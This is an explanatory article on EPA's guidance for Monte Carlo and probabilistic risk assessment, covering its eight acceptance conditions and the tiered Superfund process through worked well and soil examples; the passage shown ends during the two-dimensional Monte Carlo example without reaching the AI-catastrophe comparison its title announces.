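# EPA's Guidance on Monte Carlo and Probabilistic Risk Assessment, and Whether Estimates of AI Catastrophe Could Meet It

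## How does a probabilistic risk assessment work?

A risk assessment estimates how likely a hazard is to cause harm, and how much. In a probabilistic risk assessment, at least one input is a probability distribution instead of a single number, so the result is a distribution too. Analysts usually compute the result by Monte Carlo analysis, in which a computer draws random values from the input distributions and runs the model on them, repeating this thousands of times. In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set conditions for accepting such work, and in 2001 it published a detailed process for hazardous waste sites. Researchers have since used the technique to estimate the probability of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence, using inputs that are almost all based on judgment. EPA's rules are one standard for evaluating their models.

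EPA's probabilistic risk assessment starts from a formula for how much of a chemical a person takes in. Nuclear engineers use the same name for a method based on event trees and fault trees, which EPA's method doesn't use. Event trees branch forward from an initial failure according to whether each safety system works. Fault trees break a system's failure down into the combinations of component failures that could cause it.

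### The point estimate

The formula belongs to Superfund, the informal name of a 1980 law that lets EPA clean up contaminated sites and make the responsible parties do the work or pay for it. According to EPA's *What is Superfund?*, the law gives the agency the funds and authority to clean up a site when no viable responsible party exists.

For drinking water, EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2001) gives the average daily dose as

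dose = (C × IR × EF × ED) / (BW × AT)

where C is the concentration of the chemical in the water, IR the intake rate, EF the exposure frequency in days per year, ED the exposure duration in years, BW body weight, and AT the averaging time, which for carcinogens is a 70-year lifetime expressed in days. The cancer risk is then

risk = dose × slope factor

The slope factor is the added lifetime probability of cancer per unit of daily dose, assuming that risk rises linearly with dose at low doses.

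For example, suppose a well contains 0.01 milligrams of a carcinogen per litre, and the carcinogen's slope factor is 0.1 per mg/kg-day. Both values are invented. The other values in the middle column below are EPA's defaults for an adult.

| Input | Point estimate | Monte Carlo run |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 0.01 mg/L | 0.01 mg/L |
| Water intake | 2 L/day | lognormal, median about 0.95 L/day |
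| Exposure frequency | 350 days/year | 350 days/year |
| Exposure duration | 30 years | 30 years |
| Body weight | 70 kg | normal, mean 71.7 kg, standard deviation 15.9 kg |
| Averaging time | 25,550 days | 25,550 days |
| Slope factor | 0.1 per mg/kg-day | 0.1 per mg/kg-day |

Over thirty years this person swallows 0.01 × 2 × 350 × 30 = 210 milligrams of the chemical. Dividing by 70 kg and 25,550 days gives a dose of about 0.000117 mg per kilogram per day. Multiplying that dose by the slope factor gives a lifetime cancer risk of about 12 in a million.

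The defaults combine cautiously high values (two litres a day, 350 days a year and thirty years at one address) with an average body weight of 70 kg. EPA chose this combination to describe the reasonable maximum exposure, which is the highest exposure it reasonably expects at a site, and it generally bases Superfund decisions on a person exposed at that level. The calculation doesn't show what share of the population faces a risk higher than 12 in a million. It could be one person in ten or one in a thousand.

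### The Monte Carlo loop

To find out, replace two of the fixed inputs with distributions, as in the right-hand column. Both come from EPA's guidance. The intake distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of intake follows a bell curve, which leaves a long tail of heavy drinkers on the right. (Its log-mean is 6.86 and its log-standard deviation 0.575, with intake in millilitres per day.) About half the population drinks more than a litre of tap water a day, and one person in ten more than two. The computer then goes through a short loop:

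1. Draw one water intake and one body weight at random from their distributions.
2. Put them into the exposure equation with the fixed inputs, and compute the risk.
3. Store the result.
4. Go back to step 1, perhaps 10,000 times.
5. Sort the stored risks and read off the percentiles.

EPA recommends thinking of each pass as one imaginary person and the whole run as a population. If the first person drinks 2 litres and weighs 65 kg, the risk is 12.6 in a million; if the second drinks 1 litre and weighs 72 kg, it is 5.7 in a million. The loop as written draws the two values independently, so a heavy person is no more likely than a light one to drink a lot. Analysts who think weight and water intake are related have to add that relationship to the model. Analysts may also have to cut off the ends of a distribution, since a bell curve for body weight gives a tiny probability to weights that no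 adult has.

A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of the results fall. With these inputs, a long simulation gives a median risk of about 5.6 in a million, a 90th percentile of 12.5, a 95th of about 16 and a 99th of about 25. The point estimate of 12 is near the 88th percentile. This is lower than one might expect from so many cautious defaults, because the simulation still uses the high values of frequency and duration for everybody. Only the cautious 2 litres has been replaced with a realistic distribution. If duration also had a distribution, with most people moving house long before thirty years, the same point estimate would fall at a higher percentile.

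Analysts plot the output as a density curve or a cumulative curve. A density curve has the possible values of the risk on the horizontal axis, and the area under it between any two values is the probability that the risk falls between them. It peaks at the most common values, and its right-hand tail covers the rare high ones. A cumulative curve rises from 0 to 1, and its height at any value is the probability that the risk is no greater than that value. The density curve shows the shape of the distribution more clearly, but the cumulative curve is more useful for decisions because a manager can look up the percentile for a level of concern, the risk above which action may be warranted. In the example, a level of concern of 10 in a million falls at about the 82nd percentile, so about 18% of the simulated people have a higher risk.

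### People and beliefs

That 18% reflects differences between people, which EPA calls variability. Surveying more residents would describe those differences better but not remove them, because some people would still drink more water than others. Uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more study may reduce. The loop samples both in the same way, so a distribution of water intakes and a distribution of guesses about the contamination can produce identical curves.

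A risk curve means very different things depending on whether it describes variability or uncertainty. Suppose 1,000 people use the well. If the curve describes variability, about 180 of them have a risk above 10 in a million. These people could in principle be identified, and are mostly those who drink a lot of the water or weigh little. Now suppose that all 1,000 drink the same amount and weigh the same, but nobody has measured the water properly. An analyst might give an 18% probability to contamination bad enough to push the risk above 10 in a million, in which case either all 1,000 people are above that level or none is. The expected number is 180 in both cases, but a water test could settle the question in the second, while no test would remove the differences between people in the first.

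*Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (US National Research Council, 1994) describes a hypothetical chemical that a large experiment shows causes tumours in mice. Scientists are evenly split on whether the result applies to humans. If it does, the chemical kills 2,000 people a year; if it does not, it kills nobody. The average is 1,000 deaths a year, but neither possibility would produce that number. The Council's committee wanted analysts to give regulators both models with their weights instead of the average.

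EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) gives both sides of an old disagreement about what a probability is. For a frequentist, it is how often an event happens in a long series of identical trials, and for a Bayesian, it is a person's degree of belief, given what that person knows. The frequentist definition easily covers a distribution of body weights, but only the Bayesian one covers a distribution over two rival theories of cancer.

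In practice most assessments contain both variability and uncertainty, and the same data can bear on each. A survey of how long workers spend indoors describes how workers differ; if the survey is small, it also leaves doubt about the true average. EPA sorts such doubts into three groups:

- parameter uncertainty, about the value of an input;
- model uncertainty, about whether the equation is the right one;
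- scenario uncertainty, about whether the assessor has left out a route of exposure or misdescribed who is exposed.

Putting the exposure equation through a Monte Carlo loop does nothing by itself about the last two. The loop takes the equation as given.

EPA advises against mixing variability and uncertainty in one output curve. An assessor who keeps them separate can report, for instance, a best estimate that 10% of people are above a given risk, and 95% confidence that the true share is no more than 20%. The usual tool for this is two-dimensional Monte Carlo analysis, which samples the variability and uncertainty distributions separately.

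### Why EPA wrote rules

Monte Carlo methods date from the 1940s, when Stanislaw Ulam used them at Los Alamos during early work on the hydrogen bomb. Environmental regulators adopted them late, partly because they lacked computing power. By 2001 a desktop computer could do in minutes what had taken days a few years earlier. Regulators were also responding to a complaint that multiplying several cautious inputs can make a point estimate overstate the risk.

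Suppose an assessor multiplies three independent inputs, each lognormal with the same spread, and sets every one at its 95th percentile. On a logarithmic scale, each input is 1.645 standard deviations above its median, so their sum is 4.9 of those standard deviations above its own median. The spread of the sum is larger than that of a single input only by a factor of the square root of three, so the result is 2.85 of its own standard deviations above the median, at about the 99.8th percentile. Multiplying the inputs produced this level of protection without anyone choosing it. *Monte Carlo Simulation in Environmental Risk Assessment* (Poulter, 1998) makes a similar point about contaminated sites, where children who eat the most soil are unlikely to eat only the most contaminated soil.

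Researchers disagreed about how much this matters at real sites. Poulter reports a calculation by David Burmaster and Robert Harris on chloroform in soil, for which New Jersey's environmental agency had used upper-bound values for three exposure factors. The point estimate was 8.3 in a million, almost nine times the 95th percentile of a Monte Carlo run, which was 0.95 in a million. But she also cites Roy Smith, who found that point estimates made under EPA's Superfund guidance were close to the 95th percentile. At the site he studied, where solvents and similar compounds had migrated into household wells, the point estimate was 1.14 in a thousand. This was between the 95th and 99th percentiles of 5,000 runs, about where EPA meant it to be. Two cases cannot settle how conservative the agency's numbers were in general, but they suggest that the answer varies from site to site and that one has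 to calculate the distribution to learn it, as the National Research Council committee also concluded.

EPA was deliberately cautious, because its policy was to give the exposed public the benefit of the doubt. The companies that stood to pay for cleanups had an obvious interest in a method that showed how cautious EPA's estimates were, and Poulter notes that this was partly why they received Monte Carlo analysis favourably. But the demand also came from inside the agency. William Ruckelshaus, then its head, said in 1984 that EPA should express risks as distributions and not as "magic numbers". Ten years later the committee found that EPA had made little progress. EPA's Superfund guidance said that quantitative uncertainty analysis was usually neither practical nor necessary, and warned that it could create a "false sense of certainty". The committee disagreed, arguing that the false certainty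 came from refusing to quantify the uncertainty, and told EPA to write guidelines.

Some of EPA's regional offices were already issuing their own guidance. Region 3's *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments* (1994) describes a practical problem with single-number estimates. When an estimate is close to the acceptable limit, slightly different assumptions would put it on the other side, so the assessor who chooses the assumptions in effect makes the manager's decision. Region 3 agreed to accept simulations, but only as a supplement to the point estimate, only for exposure and not for toxicity, and only if it had approved a work plan beforehand. It had substantial reservations. The software of the day could not separate variability from uncertainty, and information on correlations between inputs was seldom available. Short studies of large populations might misrepresent long exposures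 in small ones. The tails of the output, which matter most to a regulator, were very sensitive to the shapes chosen for the input distributions. Region 8 issued its own guidance in 1995.

Practitioners were drawing up standards at the same time. *Principles of Good Practice for the Use of Monte Carlo Techniques* (Burmaster and Anderson, 1994) proposed 14 principles for people who perform or review these assessments, partly to make analysts distinguish their assumptions from their data. In May 1996 EPA held a workshop for Monte Carlo specialists from inside and outside the agency to work out how to prepare or review such an analysis (*Summary Report for the Workshop on Monte Carlo Analysis*, 1996). An agency panel turned the workshop's recommendations into 16 guiding principles, which EPA published in March 1997. Two months later Deputy Administrator Fred Hansen issued the policy, under which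 EPA would evaluate a Monte Carlo assessment as it did any other, provided the assessment met eight conditions.

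## What must an assessment show before EPA will accept it?

EPA's *Policy for Use of Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessment* (1997) tells staff not to reject an assessment merely because the analyst used Monte Carlo methods. It sets eight conditions for assessments that use Monte Carlo or other probabilistic techniques. Meeting them gets an assessment reviewed but does not guarantee approval. In the memo that accompanied the policy, *Use of Probabilistic Techniques (Including Monte Carlo Analysis) in Risk Assessment*, Hansen (1997) called the conditions a "baseline set" that an analysis must meet before EPA accepts it for "further review and evaluation".

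The conditions come from the sixteen guiding principles. EPA regarded these principles as a minimum and did not want them to hinder better methods. The table summarizes the principles EPA listed under each condition.

| Condition | Guiding principles behind it |
|---|---|
| 1. State the purpose and scope | None listed |
| 2. Document methods, data and assumptions well enough for others to reproduce the results | 4: justify any data borrowed from another population; 5: follow sound sampling practice, especially for the tails; 6: be explicit about expert judgment; 11: describe the model and all its equations |
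| 3. Report sensitivity analyses | 1: run preliminary sensitivity analyses; 2: use distributions only for the pathways and inputs that matter |
| 4. Account for dependence between inputs | 1, as above; 14: discuss dependencies and correlations |
| 5. Describe every input and output distribution | 3: use data to choose input distributions; 7: keep variability and uncertainty distinct; 8: recognise that methods of handling the two differ; 10: disclose the uncertainties left out; 12: give details of the inputs; 13: give details of the outputs |
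| 6. Show that the results are numerically stable | 9: check the stability of the tails as well as the centre |
| 7. Report a point estimate | 15: calculate and present point estimates |
| 8. Align exposure with the toxicity value | None listed |
| No condition | 16: present the results at several levels of detail |

*Guidance on application*, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, also recommends all sixteen principles as good practice, in slightly different words.

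### The eight conditions

An assessment has to include a problem formulation, in which the assessor lists the questions to answer, defines the harm to measure, and discusses any group that is unusually exposed or susceptible, such as children or the elderly. At a Superfund site, a reviewer also checks that the assessor has traced each route the chemical could take from its source to a person. The well example from the previous section would fail if its author presented the result as the risk to "residents", because it uses adult body weights and water intakes and so gives no information about a baby fed on formula mixed with tap water. EPA listed no numbered principle here, but in the same document it called a clear statement of purpose the "critical first step" of an exposure assessment.

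The second condition, documentation, requires enough detail for somebody else to run the analysis again and get the same answer. A reviewer needs the formulas, the data, the names of the models and software, and every assumption that significantly affects the result. In its 2001 Superfund guidance, EPA also wanted companies to hand over their computer code or spreadsheets so that staff could verify the results. The assessor must also discuss how well the data represent the people at risk. EPA gives the example of a local survey in which people eat five to ten times as much fish as similar populations elsewhere. The survey may be right, but the assessor should discuss the possible bias and its effect on the risk estimate. An assessment fails this condition if it names a commercial program but leaves out the equations, or if it applies survey data from one region to another without comment.

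EPA wants a sensitivity analysis showing how the result changes when the analyst changes the inputs, the exposure pathways or the structure of the model. It expects the analyst to use those findings to assign distributions to the inputs that matter most. Minor inputs can stay fixed if the analyst lists them and gives reasons, because readers may otherwise mistake a fixed number for a true constant. A reviewer of the well example would object that exposure duration stayed fixed at thirty years, even though the risk is proportional to it.

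Dependence between inputs can change a result substantially. Suppose that heavier people in the well example tend to drink more water, with a correlation of 0.5 (an invented value). The share of people with a risk above 10 in a million then falls from about 18% to about 12%, and the 95th percentile falls from about 16 in a million to about 13, because fewer small people drink large amounts. In a model that multiplies two inputs, the same correlation would raise the upper tail. An analyst who suspects a relationship but has no data on it should try a range of assumed dependencies and report how each changes the findings.

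Poulter describes a case in which EPA itself may have combined input values that are unlikely to occur together. The agency had simulated landfills to estimate how much waste chemicals are diluted as they migrate. A critic, Mark Shere, concluded that some of the simulated landfills combined the soil of Phoenix, the rainfall of Seattle and the population density of Newark. Each value was realistic alone, but nobody is likely to build a landfill in sandy soil in a crowded, rainy place. EPA had replied to similar comments that its model checked for impossible combinations.

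The fifth condition covers every input and output distribution and requires most of the paperwork. For each distribution, EPA wants a table of the data and two graphs, a density curve and a cumulative curve, placed one above the other on the same horizontal scale with the mean marked. The assessor must justify the choice of each distribution and, where possible, separate variability from uncertainty. Some errors are easy to spot, such as using a lognormal distribution for the fraction of a chemical that the body absorbs, which allows impossible values above 1. It is harder to detect that an analyst tried a long list of distributions and kept whichever scored best on a statistical test of fit, a practice EPA calls "statistically incorrect".

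Numerical stability is simpler to check. The analyst repeats the simulation with different random numbers and sees how much the results change. In the well example, the 95th percentile typically shifts between runs by one or two per cent with 10,000 passes, and by well over ten per cent with 100. EPA advises analysts to use more passes than they think necessary and to record the random number seeds, the starting values a computer uses to generate its draws. A report that gives an extreme percentile from one short run fails this condition. More passes cannot correct bad inputs, so EPA also asks for a written discussion of how good the information is in the tails of the input distributions.

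The seventh condition requires a point estimate, "if possible", with an explanation of where it falls on the probabilistic curve. EPA says that when the point estimate and the probabilistic results are very different, the usual reason is that the analyst has changed the data or the methods. Suppose a company replaces EPA's default soil intake with a much lower figure from a new survey, runs a simulation, and presents the lower risk as the benefit of Monte Carlo analysis. Under this condition, the company must show how much of the reduction came from the survey.

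The last condition, alignment with toxicity values, prevents an assessor from making conflicting assumptions about the same person. Some published toxicity values give the risk per unit of concentration in drinking water and are based on an adult who weighs 70 kg and drinks two litres a day. If an assessor draws each person's weight and intake at random and then applies such a value, the calculation uses both the drawn figures and the built-in ones for every simulated person. The well example avoids this because its slope factor applies to a dose per kilogram of body weight.

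### Adequate data and credible assumptions

EPA also states in the policy, outside the list of conditions, that probabilistic techniques can be viable tools "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions". It defines neither "adequate" nor "credible". The wording makes this look like a separate requirement, because it concerns whether the technique can work at all, while the conditions concern what the assessor has to do and report. In 2001 EPA combined the two, saying that assessments should generally comply with each condition to ensure that their data are adequate and their assumptions credible. This seems optimistic, because a simulation can be fully documented and stable even when its most important input is a guess.

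The amount of data needed depends on the assessment's purpose. If the analyst only wants to know which inputs matter, EPA accepts rough ranges based on what is physically plausible. If the decision depends on the exact shape of the output curve, the inputs need much more care. A probabilistic assessment doesn't necessarily need more data than a point estimate. According to the Superfund guidance, the two approaches give equally uncertain results when information on important exposure variables is lacking. But EPA also warns there that a probabilistic result may convey a "false sense of accuracy" when data are sparse.

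Some specialists thought EPA had misunderstood the problem. In peer-review comments on a later draft EPA white paper (EPA 2014), a reviewer objected to EPA calling the amount of data needed a controversy. The reviewer argued that the amount depends on the method, and that an analyst who treats probability as degree of belief can do an assessment with whatever data are convenient. The reviewer is right about what an analyst can calculate, but that does not settle whether a regulator should act on the result. EPA's only general answer to that question is the proviso.

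Before the policy existed, EPA had treated missing data as a reason not to run a simulation. Poulter cites a 1993 case in which an industry group argued that the agency should have used Monte Carlo analysis to estimate how fast chloroform breaks down in groundwater. EPA answered that it lacked the necessary data. The court appeared to accept this but ultimately ruled that the group had raised the issue too late.

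### Judgment and omitted uncertainty

EPA's Principle 6 allows expert judgment in two forms. The analyst can turn experts' opinions into an input distribution for the simulation, or use them to choose plausible alternative scenarios and analyse each one separately. When using judgment in either form, the analyst "should be very explicit about its use". If distributions based on judgment have an appreciable effect on the outcome, EPA considers it "critical to highlight this" when describing the uncertainty.

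EPA gives two reasons for this. Distributions based mainly on judgment reflect the opinions of particular people and may be considerably biased. Readers may also give them the same weight as distributions based on hard data unless the analyst documents where they came from. EPA also sees advantages in using expert judgment, because experts can indicate the limits of current knowledge and help identify which inputs need data. The agency acknowledges that every exposure assessment uses some judgment.

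A footnote to the principle takes its definition of an expert from a 1996 report on radiation risk. An expert has superior knowledge from training and experience, access to the relevant information, and the ability to use it. Peers, or the people running the study, must also recognise the person as qualified to judge the assumptions, models and parameters at the level of detail required. This last requirement is hard to meet for a quantity nobody has ever observed, though under the definition the people running the study can decide who qualifies.

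Principle 6 doesn't limit how many inputs may come from judgment or require a formal elicitation procedure. An assessment built entirely on experts' opinions would therefore not violate it if the analyst said so prominently. It would still have to meet the proviso about adequate data and credible assumptions.

Principle 10 starts from the premise that nobody can characterise every uncertainty in a model and its data. The analyst should try to identify all the types of uncertainty that affect the analysis, then disclose which ones it does and does not represent. Where there is no objective measure, a qualitative account may be enough, such as a ranking of the sources of uncertainty by importance.

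For the well, the list of omissions would be long. The simulation leaves out errors in measuring the contamination, doubt about whether cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose, and any vapour that people breathe in while showering. A reader who saw only the curve might assume that its width covered all of these. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration made a similar point in a 1997 rule on a solvent, which Poulter quotes: "Quantification of uncertainty does not equate with reducing uncertainty". The agency added that if the underlying assumptions are wrong, the analysis may understate the uncertainty.

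### What the policy does not cover

In human health assessments, the conditions and principles apply to exposure but not to dose-response, the relationship between the dose of a chemical and the probability of harm. EPA explained that most probabilistic work on human health had dealt only with exposure, and that using these methods for dose-response needed further study. The exclusion does not apply to assessments of risks to wildlife and ecosystems.

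The well example follows this rule. It uses the same slope factor for everyone, so its output is a distribution of exposures multiplied by a constant. If the true slope factor is half the assumed one, every risk on the curve is twice what it should be, and a reader couldn't tell from the curve's shape.

The exclusion also preserves some of EPA's caution. Poulter notes that under guidelines EPA proposed in 1996, assessors would derive cancer potency from a lower confidence limit on the dose that harms 10% of the test animals, which makes the chemical look more potent than the best estimate does. Replacing that cautious value with a distribution would tend to lower the estimated risks. A more basic difficulty is the one the National Research Council committee raised about averaging rival theories of cancer. Poulter cites a study of formaldehyde by John Evans and colleagues that combined such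 theories and found a median risk many orders of magnitude below the 90th percentile.

EPA promised more research on dose-response in 1997. In 2001, it still discouraged probabilistic dose-response assessments for individual Superfund sites, saying that each contaminant needed a national consensus. It told anyone who wanted to attempt one to contact the Superfund office about contributing to a national process.

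As guidance, the policy also creates no legal rights or obligations, and EPA kept its discretion over how to assess risk in any particular case. A company cannot use the policy to force EPA to rely on its assessment, even if the assessment meets all eight conditions, and no one can delay a decision by complaining that EPA applied the policy differently elsewhere. EPA still posts the policy on a web page last updated in August 2025.

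The Superfund guidance has a similar disclaimer, but parts of the process it describes can become binding on an individual company. EPA tells its regional offices generally not to accept a probabilistic analysis unless they have approved a work plan for it. EPA also recommends writing that requirement into consent decrees and cleanup orders, which are enforceable.

Poulter explains that courts usually cannot review guidance itself, so an opponent of the policy has to wait until EPA applies it in a specific decision. The wait is longer at Superfund sites, because courts usually cannot review a cleanup plan until the cleanup is carried out. Even then, judges tend to defer to an agency on technical questions.

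### Disclosure or quality?

Poulter described the eight conditions as "largely directed toward requiring full explanations" of data, assumptions and methods. Her description fits the policy's wording, which tells assessors to discuss, document, present, report and explain. EPA set no minimum sample size, no minimum number of simulation passes and no maximum share of inputs based on judgment. An assessor could adopt a weak assumption, describe it as weak, show its effect on the result, and still meet most of the conditions.

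Some of the requirements concern the quality of the work, not just its disclosure. The analyst has to discuss dependence between inputs and include it in the calculation, give distributions to the inputs that matter, and match exposures to toxicity values. The work also has to be reproducible, which a reviewer can test by rerunning the model.

The reviewers' checklist in the 2001 Superfund guidance goes further. Reviewers ask whether the data sources are documented and appropriate for the site, whether the cut-offs applied to distributions make sense, and whether correlations are treated reasonably. They also ask whether the tail is stable enough for the decision at hand, and whether the assessor has reported more significant figures than the uncertainty justifies. These questions concern quality but have no numerical pass marks, and EPA's regional staff make the final judgment. So the agency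 made disclosure the general rule and left quality mostly to reviewers. This allows flexibility, and Poulter herself thought that very specific guidelines, rigidly applied, could prevent analysts from fitting an assessment to the case. But it also means that an assessor cannot know in advance how much data will be enough.

Legal decisions from before the policy partly support both approaches. The Interior Board of Land Appeals, an administrative tribunal, has heard disputes over oil and gas leases that the government valued using Monte Carlo simulation. In 1983 it overturned the rejection of a bid because the government had referred to a simulation without explaining it. In 1987 it upheld another rejection, and Poulter finds that it generally upheld rejections when the government had adequately disclosed and explained its inputs and assumptions. But explaining a bad assumption is not always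 enough. In 1994 a federal appeals court rejected EPA's risk estimate for selenium, which assumed children had daily contact with places such as highway medians.

Disclosure can improve quality if somebody uses it. In the landfill dispute, Shere complained in part that EPA had not adequately explained how its model would exclude impossible combinations. A full explanation would have let outsiders check, but they would still have needed time and expertise, which Poulter expected industry to have far more often than community groups living near Superfund sites. Federal grants for technical help were limited to $50,000. Principle 16 suggests a one-page summary for readers who want only the outline and fuller versions for specialists, but it is the only one of the sixteen principles that EPA did not attach to any condition.

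## When does a Superfund assessment go beyond a single number?

EPA's 1997 policy recommends starting with a simple calculation and adding complexity, such as Monte Carlo analysis, only when the decision requires it. *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001), the Superfund guidance cited above, sets out the procedure for hazardous waste sites. EPA still posts it on its *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund (RAGS) Volume III* web page, last updated in September 2025. Every site gets a point estimate. The risk manager, the official who decides what to do about the site, then either stops there or asks for further analysis.

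### The three tiers

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Point estimates | One-dimensional Monte Carlo | Advanced methods, chiefly two-dimensional Monte Carlo |
| Sensitivity analysis | Each exposure route's share of the risk; change one input at a time | Vary all the inputs together and rank them by their correlation with the risk | Vary the parameters of the distributions; try other distributions and models |
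| Output | One risk for an average person, one for the reasonable maximum exposure | A distribution of risk | A distribution of risk with confidence limits |
| Question for the manager | Does the estimate exceed the level of concern? | Where does the level of concern fall on the distribution? | Where does it fall, and is the remaining uncertainty acceptable? |

Tier 2 is the loop described in the first section. EPA calls it one-dimensional because its input distributions should all describe variability or, less often, all describe uncertainty. An analyst who is unsure about one input can still test its effect in Tier 2 by running the simulation separately with low, middle and high values for that input.

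Tier 3 also includes more specialised methods, such as geostatistics, which uses the locations of soil samples to estimate contamination between them, and microexposure modelling, which adds up a person's exposure over many short periods instead of averaging it over decades. EPA doesn't insist on the boundaries between tiers, so an assessor could use geostatistics to improve the concentration estimate for a Tier 2 simulation. The agency cares more that people discuss each move to a higher tier and record their reasons.

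### Stopping or going on

Each tier ends at what EPA calls a scientific/management decision point. The assessor presents the results, and the manager decides whether they are good enough to act on, considering the risk, cost, schedule, agency policy, and the concerns of residents and companies. If they are, the manager leaves the tiered process and completes the site study. Otherwise the manager can ask for better work within the same tier, collect more data, or move up to the next tier.

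If the risk is clearly below the level of concern and confidence is high, the manager can decide on no further action. If the risk is clearly above that level and confidence is high, or if the contamination may exceed a national standard such as a drinking-water limit, the manager can go straight to choosing a cleanup.

The difficult cases are in between. EPA's Superfund regulations set a range for cancer risk of 1 to 100 in a million. EPA's standard example of an insufficient Tier 1 result is an estimate inside this range in which the manager has little confidence. But a simulation is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. The well in the first section had a point estimate of 12 in a million. If the manager would act only above 100 in a million, a simulation is unlikely to matter, because the estimate is already far below that even with cautious inputs. If the manager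 would act above 10 in a million, the estimate is just over that level and a simulation could change the decision.

For wildlife, EPA has an easier version of this test. The assessor compares the animals' exposure with two doses from toxicity studies, the highest that caused no significant harm and the lowest that did. If even a highly exposed animal gets less than the no-harm dose, or an average animal gets more than the harmful one, a simulation probably won't change the decision, but it may help in the cases in between.

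A manager may have other reasons to move from Tier 1 to Tier 2. The case for taking no action is stronger if the point estimate turns out to be at the 99th percentile of the distribution. When a site clearly needs cleaning up, a simulation can help the manager decide how clean it has to be.

EPA gives three reasons for going from Tier 2 to Tier 3:

- the high end of the risk distribution is close to the regulatory range, and confidence in the distribution is low;
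- several inputs contribute heavily to the uncertainty, so that rerunning a one-dimensional simulation for every combination becomes impractical;
- the point estimate and the simulation disagree, with the point estimate outside the 90th to 99.9th percentiles.

In the last case, EPA first suggests re-examining the inputs, because a disagreement that large may come from the choice of values or distributions. EPA does not define "clearly", "close" or "high confidence" numerically, so two managers could reasonably treat the same result differently.

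### The work plan

EPA generally does not accept a probabilistic analysis unless the regional risk assessor and the site's project manager have approved a work plan before the work starts. The plan summarises the point estimate and explains what a simulation would add. It also covers the adequacy of the sampling, the models, the source of each distribution, the treatment of the concentration, the sensitivity analysis and the software, including its random number generator. Moving up a tier requires a revised plan.

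EPA's reason for the rule is that a probabilistic assessment takes time and effort. Reviewers have to discuss the input distributions and rerun the simulations, and may need to hire outside specialists. The rule also makes it harder for a company to try out different distributions and submit only the run with the most convenient result. EPA doesn't give this as a reason, but in its advice on wildlife it warns against using simulation simply to generate an alternative to the point estimate.

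### EPA's hypothetical site

EPA illustrates the process with an invented site, a 100-acre former federal facility that will become a wildlife refuge. A carcinogen called ChemX has contaminated the soil, most heavily in a five-acre spill area. A fishery biologist will work in the spill area and an ornithologist on the other 95 acres. The level of concern is 100 in a million.

In Tier 1, the assessor assumes that the biologist swallows 100 milligrams of soil a day, 225 days a year, for 25 years. The soil contains 8,444 milligrams of ChemX per kilogram, so the biologist swallows about 4,750 milligrams of ChemX over that period. Dividing by a body weight of 70 kg and a lifetime of 25,550 days, then multiplying by a slope factor of 0.055, gives a risk of 146 in a million. Absorption through the skin adds 96 in a million and dust in the air adds almost nothing, for a total of about 240 in a million.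 The same calculation for the ornithologist gives 66 in a million.

The manager exits the process for the ornithologist's 95 acres because the estimate is below the level of concern and EPA considers it protective. The manager continues the process for the spill area. The decisions don't quite match EPA's standard example, since the estimate inside the regulatory range led to an exit and the one above it led to more analysis. The deciding factors were how close the 240 was to the level of concern and whether the default inputs caused the excess. People at the stakeholder meeting worry about the workers' health and about the habitat and jobs that a cleanup might destroy. They also doubt that the default of 25 years fits this job.

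The assessor then runs a preliminary simulation with rough distributions. Soil intake gets a triangular distribution from 0 to 100 milligrams a day with its peak at 50, and time in the job gets a distribution from national employment data with a mean of 11.7 years. Time in the job has the strongest correlation with risk, at 0.86, compared with 0.30 for soil intake. Because collecting better data on this input is feasible, the assessor surveys 20 fishery biologists. They average 14 years in the job, and one has 44.

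| Risk per million in the spill area | Preliminary | Refined with the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 240 | 310 |
| 50th percentile | 57 | 67 |
| 90th percentile | 130 | 160 |
| 95th percentile | 160 | 210 |
| 99th percentile | 240 | 320 |
| 99.9th percentile | 390 | 530 |

The survey raises the estimated risk. Interpolating between the percentiles gives an increase from about 19% to about 28% in the share of biologists above the level of concern. The point estimate also rises, by an amount that implies the default 25 years was replaced with about 32. Both simulations put the point estimate at about the 99th percentile, so it was cautious, but even the risk at the 95th percentile, EPA's usual starting point for decisions, isn't below 100 in a million. The manager therefore ends the assessment at Tier 2, and the stakeholders agree to remove the surface soil from the five acres and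 cover the refuge area with clean fill.

This example demonstrates the procedure clearly but leaves out what may be the most important uncertainty, which is the average concentration. The figure of 8,444 is a 95% upper confidence limit on that average, which EPA uses so that sparse sampling is unlikely to understate the contamination. The 15 samples from the spill area average only 2,372. One sample, at 21,296, accounts for 60% of their total, and the other fourteen average about 1,000.

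Risk is proportional to concentration, so the refined 95th percentile exceeds the level of concern only if the true average is above about 4,000. Using the sample average instead of the upper limit would give a 95th percentile of 59 in a million. The result also depends on the method used to calculate the limit. EPA used Land's method, which applies to lognormal data. The consultancy Integral notes in *EPA Revs Up ProUCL* that version 5.2 of EPA's statistical software uses this method for such data, but that it can produce exceedingly high values. The textbook method based on Student's t would give a limit of about 4,800 and a 95th percentile of about 120 in a million, but it tends to set the limit too low for data this skewed.

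The cleanup may still be right, because a site where one sample in fifteen is that contaminated could easily have other hot spots, and EPA's policy is to protect people against that possibility. But more soil samples might have been more useful to the manager than the assessor's survey of biologists about their careers. The sensitivity analysis could not have shown this, because the concentration was fixed and so had no correlation with anything. EPA writes in the same guidance that incomplete knowledge of concentrations is often the major source of uncertainty in Superfund assessments.

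### Two-dimensional Monte Carlo

The cheapest way to examine an uncertain concentration is to repeat the simulation with the lower and upper confidence limits. EPA prefers such repeated runs when only a few quantities are uncertain, because they are easier to do and to explain. With many uncertain quantities, it prefers two-dimensional Monte Carlo analysis, which puts one loop inside another:

1. In the outer loop, draw a value for each uncertain quantity.
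2. Hold those values fixed. In the inner loop, simulate a population of different people and record the percentiles of their risk.
3. Go back to step 1 and repeat, perhaps several hundred times.
4. Sort the recorded values of a percentile, such as the 95th, to see how uncertain it is.

EPA's example is another invented site, with 500 milligrams of a carcinogen per kilogram of soil and a slope factor of 0.1. People differ in how many days a year and how many years they are exposed, so those two inputs vary in the inner loop. The outer loop varies two uncertain quantities: the daily soil intake to assume for a highly exposed person (50 to 200 milligrams) and the longest time anyone stays (26 to 40 years).

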